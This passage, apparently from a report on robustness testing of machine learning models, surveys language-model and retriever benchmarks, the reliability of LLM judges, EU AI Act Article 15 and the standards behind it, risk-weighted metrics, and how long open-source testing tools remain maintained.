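Other projects from those years had a wider scope. *In Transformer We Trust* (2026) describes Robustness Gym, which combined tests on subgroups of the data, typing errors and rephrasings, adversarial attacks, and hand-picked difficult examples. HELM, a large evaluation of language models that Stanford first published in 2022, altered its questions, for example by adding typing errors, and counted the worst result for each question. *DecodingTrust* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separate scores for adversarial text and for unfamiliar data.

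### Current language models

The models in those early tests are now several generations old, but newer models are still sensitive to small changes in wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in popular benchmarks without changing their meaning. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Such changes accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's performance. A ranking based on one wording is therefore unreliable even without adversarial attacks.

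*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that grades students' answers and found that swapped synonyms reduced its reliability more than typing errors, scanning errors or inserted words did. But some of the swaps had changed the meaning of the answer or broken its grammar, so a lower grade could be correct. Typing errors in the instructions could similarly change the task, so *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) put them only into the data.

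Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, cover all three kinds of input change in one study. A retriever is a program that finds documents relevant to a question, and many now use a language model to compare the two. The tests include:

- 30 datasets covering different tasks, types of question and document sources
- five rewordings of the questions: misspellings, a different word order, synonyms, paraphrases and more natural phrasing
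- attacks that add misleading documents to the collection.

A plain average over the datasets can mislead, because they differ in size and difficulty. Li and colleagues use a linear mixed-effects model instead. In its simplest form, it splits each result into parts:

$$\text{result}=\mu+\alpha_{\text{model}}+u_{\text{dataset}}+\varepsilon$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α is the retriever's own contribution, u is how easy or hard the dataset is, and ε is the remaining variation. The estimate of α describes how well a retriever does on a typical dataset, but it isn't an expected risk, because a user who asks mostly medical questions needs results weighted towards medical data.

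For the rewordings, the study reports the relative drop in performance. It doesn't combine its three parts into one score, and the results support that choice. Retrievers based on language models withstood both misspellings and attacks by someone with full access to the retriever better than older retrievers did. Synonyms remained difficult for all types. Retrievers specialised in complex reasoning often did worse on the wider range of datasets.

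For models that write free text, measuring the loss is uncertain. An image classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer to a harmful request is harmful takes judgment, which researchers often leave to a second language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels and found that their performance could fall close to random guessing when the attack, the tested model or the type of harm changed.

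A judge's mistakes can shrink the measured difference between models. Suppose attacks succeed against one model 10% of the time and against another 40% of the time, and the judge recognises 60% of harmful answers but also flags 40% of harmless ones. The measured success rates would be 42% and 48%, so a difference of 30 percentage points would shrink to 6. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of writing than on the other's, the ranking could reverse.

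Language models also show a conflict between quality and stability. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested models on data analysis, using neutral prompts and prompts that pushed towards a particular conclusion. Its composite score covered the choice of method, the accuracy of the result and the depth of the answer. The most capable models scored highest with neutral prompts, but their scores also fell the most under pressure. As with the trajectory predictors, a strong model may still score higher than weaker ones after a larger drop. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness in general as a collection of related abilities that can conflict.

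### What carries over between fields

The same procedure works for driving, tabular data and language models. Testers choose the scenarios, create changes to the inputs, remove the invalid ones, run the model and report its ordinary performance next to its performance in each scenario. The report can have the same format for all three, with an average for random corruptions, a worst case for attacks and the share of changes that were valid. Most of the tests above omit the share of valid changes, but without it a reader can't tell whether a low score comes from the model's mistakes or from invalid test inputs.

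The changes themselves have to come from each field.

| | Driving | Tabular data | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a valid change keeps | plausible movement | possible values and combinations | the meaning and the correct answer |
| size of a change | a scene's rank in the dataset | standard deviations and distances between categories | share of characters or words |
| published result | error relative to a reference model | score from 0 to 100, or average change in prediction | accuracy or relative drop for each kind of change |

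A pass mark for one score can't be applied to another either. AURORA sets its boundary for "robust" at 61, but the scores for trajectory predictors have no equivalent boundary, and a score of 1 there means that a model is equal to a reference model. Some sectors also have legal requirements.

Expected damage could in principle provide a common unit, but each field would need its own data to calculate it. A network operator can estimate the cost of a missed intrusion from past incidents. For trajectory prediction, a car maker would have to find out how often a two-metre error makes the car brake needlessly or fail to brake, which also depends on the rest of the car's software.

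## Robustness assessment under the EU AI Act and its standards

The neurocat and Volkswagen team hoped in 2020 that risk scores might one day support certificates for machine learning models. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, now gives companies a legal reason to produce this kind of evidence. It requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and their providers (the companies that put them on the market) to demonstrate it. Broadly, a system is high-risk if its failure could seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights, as with software in medical devices or programs that rank job applicants.

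### Article 15 and the definition of risk

The duties are in Article 15 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page prints in full.

| Paragraph | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. |
| 2 | The Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. |
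| 3 | Providers state the accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. |
| 4 | Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. |
| 5 | Systems must withstand outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. |

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers much of what testers examine with random corruptions and distribution shifts, and paragraph 5 covers adversarial perturbations. Neither requires a score that combines the results.

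Paragraph 4 also lets providers achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, so the duty applies to the whole system, not just the model. A classifier that fails on very dark X-rays might be acceptable if the device detects such images and passes them to a doctor, even though the model alone would do badly in a corruption test.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict. In PRBench, adversarial training protected networks against attacks but lowered their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both but does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for more robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise Article 15 for setting general goals without metrics or acceptable limits.

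Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Expected risk, which multiplies the two, fits this definition, but the wording also leaves room for other ways of combining them. For example, a 10% chance of a loss of 1 and a 0.001% chance of a loss of 10,000 both have an expected loss of 0.1. A regulator could still treat the rarer, larger loss as the greater risk.

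### New dates and missing standards

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The current edition of *Article 15* gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment
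- 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The postponement is largely due to a lack of standards. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in preparing the standards made compliance more burdensome than expected.

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a system whose provider follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees would have to show why. Using one is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to justify its own method. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate areas in the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC,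 the two bodies writing the standards.

The standards were originally due in April 2025. In October of that year, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main ones ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. That target now looks unachievable for the robustness standard. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body, shows that the robustness part became a separate project, EN 18229-5, on 4 August 2026, and lists no draft for it.

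| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | overview of robustness tests for neural networks | published in 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | formal methods, which use mathematical proof | published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | statistical methods | draft for comment, December 2025 |
| EN 18229-4 | accuracy | project begun in August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | robustness | project begun in August 2026 |
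| prEN 18282 | cybersecurity | with national bodies for comment since May 2026 |

The numbering of the standards has changed. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, which is from Spain's AI supervisor and is not legally binding, refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and listed no part on robustness.

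The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples, so the European standards will probably separate attacks from other input changes, as the Act does. Its planned publication date is 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page. Its abstract on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page mentions objective criteria for judging security measures, but no particular test, limit or score.

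### What the ISO draft asks for

Of these documents, the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers testing in the most detail. ISO (2025) circulated it for comment in December 2025, and it covers only neural networks. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system could literally achieve this, so the organisation doing the test has to state which circumstances it means.

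The draft illustrates this with a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Background voices and a cheap microphone are difficult conditions within its intended domain and correspond to random corruptions. Austrian German lies outside that domain and corresponds to a new domain. If the developers expected equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, its performance may change even though every voice is of a familiar kind. This corresponds to a subpopulation shift.

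The draft describes several ways to test a network:

| Method | What the tester measures | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| performance drop | results on normal data minus results on changed data | the drop is below a threshold |
| targeted test | share of cases that fail, for example after swapping letters in a text | the failure rate is below a threshold |
| reliability engineering | probability that a random change causes a failure | the probability is below a critical level |
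| separability or curvature | an estimate of the smallest harmful change, or the shape of the network's outputs | comparison between models only |

The draft contains no numerical thresholds. The organisation chooses its own before the assessment, based on the task and existing good practice, and justifies the choice in its documentation. If it has not set thresholds at the start of the project, it can set them during development, after measuring the network's baseline performance. This is practical because developers may not know at first what is achievable, but it also tempts them to choose thresholds that their network already meets.

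The choice of attack gives similar freedom. For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests measuring the error rate at a fixed attack budget and lists the single-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as possible methods. The network trained with guided complement entropy withstood a single-step attack much better than it withstood projected gradient descent, so it could pass one test and fail the other under the same error-rate limit.

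Under the draft, testers must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and also "meaningful combinations". Ten types of perturbation make 45 pairs, and the organisation decides which are meaningful. The draft doesn't require a total over all the tests. As of October 2026, providers therefore have no official robustness threshold to meet or composite score to calculate.

### Robustness of what, and to what

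Tamponi and colleagues propose replacing the general question of whether a system is robust with two narrower ones. One is "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. For a children's video filter, precision matters most, because showing one harmful video is worse than blocking several harmless ones. A shop using a system to detect shoplifters may accept false alarms to miss fewer thefts. In either case, a test that reported only accuracy could overlook the failure that matters.

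"Robustness to what" is the set of changes the system has to withstand. Three things determine this set and the way to test it:

- The use case includes the task and the surroundings. A hospital system may meet scanners with other settings or patients with several illnesses at once.
- The data determine what a change looks like, such as blur in pictures or typing errors in texts.
- The model determines which weaknesses are likely. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique for training networks, can raise accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

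Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies that used convolutional networks to detect disease in images. In the first, researchers tested networks that detect kidney cancer in tissue samples, using six attacks at three strengths each. They measured the AUROC before and after the attacks, and the share of attacks that succeeded. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, tested it on American X-rays and compared the AUROC. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that even similar applications can need very different tests.

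The two studies' tests differed considerably, but this doesn't show that they had to. The researchers chose what to study, and a tuberculosis classifier could also be attacked. The kidney cancer study trained its model on one collection of tissue samples and tested it on another from Aachen, so it also involved a change of data source. Both studies followed the same basic steps of measuring the AUROC, changing the data and measuring the AUROC again.

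### A common procedure from French industry

Those steps are the core of a procedure that Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (2024), describe for Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. Before the test, the engineers state the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour at a given strength of perturbation. They then proceed as follows:

1. They record the task, the type of data and the perturbation, such as a change in brightness.
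2. They choose a suitable testing tool.
3. They apply the perturbation to the test data and measure the model's performance.
4. They compare the result with the performance on unchanged data.
5. If the difference is within the limit, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, they reduce the perturbation until the model stays within the limit. If it is far too large, they stop and report the result.

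In a hypothetical example, a weld inspection model is allowed to lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy at blur level 4. It loses 4 points at that level and 2.5 at level 3. The model therefore tolerates level 3 but still fails the original requirement, and the engineers should report that failure. Awadid and Robert also suggest continuing the test down to almost no perturbation to show the whole range.

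The procedure doesn't mention sampling error, which can matter near the limit. If the 4-point drop comes from 500 pictures, and no picture changes from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.3 to 5.7 points, so the true drop could be within the limit. A 2.5-point drop on 500 pictures would be similarly weak evidence that the model meets the limit.

Confiance.ai provides tools for images and time series. One of them, AIMOS, links simulated faults to physical causes, such as motion blur to a vibrating camera and missing lines of pixels to a damaged sensor. Another runs attacks such as projected gradient descent. The programme tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in factories, but the results are confidential. Awadid and Robert report that feedback from companies improved AIMOS. This is some evidence that engineers can use the procedure,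 but it doesn't show that models that pass it fail less often in use.

### One procedure or standards for each field

The case for a common procedure is mainly practical. An assessor can learn one method and apply it to many products, and a company doesn't need a new documentation system for each market it sells in. A common procedure also covers new kinds of products before anyone has written a standard for them. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are efficient to write and maintain.

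Tamponi and colleagues object that such standards leave the hard decisions to the provider. Two makers of tuberculosis classifiers could both follow the ISO draft and call their products robust, even if one allowed a drop of 2 points at an unfamiliar hospital and the other a drop of 10. They also point out that the Commission asked the standards bodies for specifications for particular fields where relevant, and for at least a range of technical options.

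One proposal combines general standards, which would define terms and principles, with standards for each field, which would list the relevant perturbations, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could contribute new methods and experience. Because the bodies could update the repository faster than a formal standard, they could drop a test once researchers had found a better one. The proposal also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems in nearly real conditions under an authority's supervision.

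The main difficulty is the amount of work. The single general standard on robustness still has no listed draft, and separate standards for medicine, education, employment and law enforcement would need many more experts. Providers might also propose tests that their own products pass, so standards bodies would have to check submissions carefully. Tamponi and colleagues say that providers' contributions would serve only as information until an official update, which limits this risk.

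The two approaches overlap, since the layered proposal also begins with common principles, but they differ on who chooses the perturbations and the limits. A common procedure leaves both choices to each provider, whereas a standard for a field would set at least the perturbations for everyone in it. A field standard is better for a hospital choosing between two classifiers, because both would have been tested under the same conditions. Only a common procedure is available for products in fields without their own standard.

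### Severity in machinery and medicine

Even with agreed perturbations and limits, a test that counted every error the same would reveal little about risk in the Act's sense. European rules required a risk assessment for machines long before the AI Act, and machinery safety researchers have dealt with probability and severity separately. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) define risk in the usual way, as a combination of the probability and severity of a hazardous event, but measure only the probability of failure under random corruption. They leave out attacks, which they regard mainly as a matter of security.

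Their metric is called minimal separation corruption robustness, or MSCR:

$$\text{MSCR}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90.25% has an MSCR of −0.05. The new element is the noise limit, which is half the distance between the two most similar data points with different labels. Noise within this limit can't move points of different classes onto the same spot, so a perfect classifier could label every noisy point correctly. Siedel and colleagues therefore interpret the score as an avoidable loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 27/255 for each colour value.

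This removes an arbitrary choice and makes classifiers comparable on one dataset. But the limit comes from a single pair of images rather than from any camera. If one image appeared twice with different labels, the limit would be zero, and adding images can only lower it or leave it unchanged. An MSCR of −0.05 therefore does not estimate how often a machine will fail in a factory.

Some of the results bear on the conflict between the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15. On a simple dataset with two input values, a model trained with slight noise was more accurate than the ordinary model even on clean data. The effect was similar but weaker on CIFAR-10. At least for small random corruptions, a provider may be able to improve robustness without losing accuracy.

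MSCR doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, so the severity has to come from knowledge of the machine. A saw might, for example, stop when a camera recognises a hand near the blade. Two classifiers for this saw could both have an MSCR of −0.05, with one mistaking hands for wood in the noisy pictures and the other mistaking wood for hands. The first could cause an amputation, while the second would stop the saw unnecessarily.

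In medicine, a missed disease can leave a patient untreated, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, build the expected risks and their costs into the performance metric. In their review of recent publications, they found that plain accuracy is still a common measure. Gesundheitsindustrie BW points out that the EU's medical device rules and the standard ISO 14971 call for systematic risk assessment.

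In its simplest form, such a calculation is

$$\text{expected cost}=C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})+C_{\text{alarm}}\,(1-\pi)\,(1-\text{specificity})$$

π is the share of patients who have the disease, sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. The two values of C are the costs of a missed case and a false alarm.

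In an invented example of how this affects a robustness test, 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. The model normally misses 10 of them and raises 45 false alarms. A new scanner and a new staining method each add 20 errors, but of different types. A missed tumour counts 15 times as much as a false alarm.

| Condition | Missed tumours | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 10 | 45 | 94.5% | 195 |
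| new scanner | 10 | 65 | 92.5% | 215 |
| new staining | 30 | 45 | 92.5% | 495 |

If accuracy may drop by at most 3 percentage points, the model passes under both new conditions. But the scanner raises the expected cost by about 10%, while the staining raises it to two and a half times its original value. A provider could detect this difference by following the ISO draft's procedure with expected cost as the performance measure.

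The result depends on the ratio of 15, which someone has to justify, so Haimerl and Reich examine how different ratios affect it. A later paper, *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, extends the approach to tasks with more than two classes. Such tasks need more cost figures, since a classifier with five diagnoses can make 20 kinds of mistake.

### Whether the testing tools will last

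Because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, providers need to test more than once. The ISO draft calls for organisations to collect new data regularly while a network is in use and test the network against the same thresholds, so they will need testing software that still runs years later.

In a study published in August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues examined how long open-source robustness tools last. Starting from tools named in earlier research, they searched GitHub and found 28, released between 2016 and 2025. Most came from universities and tested deep learning models against attacks, and few supported language models. In January 2026, 22 of the tools were inactive, five were active, and the owner of the remaining one had closed it to changes.

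They estimated a typical lifespan using survival analysis, a method from medicine that can include tools still active. Leaving out the closed tool, they estimated a median of 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years, before a tool went 180 days without a change. The probability of remaining active was 92.44% after one year and 30.42% after five. A medical device used for ten years would therefore probably outlast the active development of the tool used to test it.

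Popular tools are not always maintained. CleverHans, a library for testing models against attacks, had more than 6,400 GitHub stars but was inactive. Active and inactive tools differed significantly on six of twelve maintenance measures after correction for multiple comparisons. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers classified tools by recent changes to their code.

The survival figures are rough because they cover only 28 tools. Inactivity also matters less for a finished program that adds blur, which may need no changes for years, than for attack software, which becomes outdated sooner.

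Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that an AI system's records include the exact version of each testing tool, its maintenance status and the software it ran with. An assessor could then repeat the original test years later. The provider would have to run a new test to find out whether the system withstands newer attacks.
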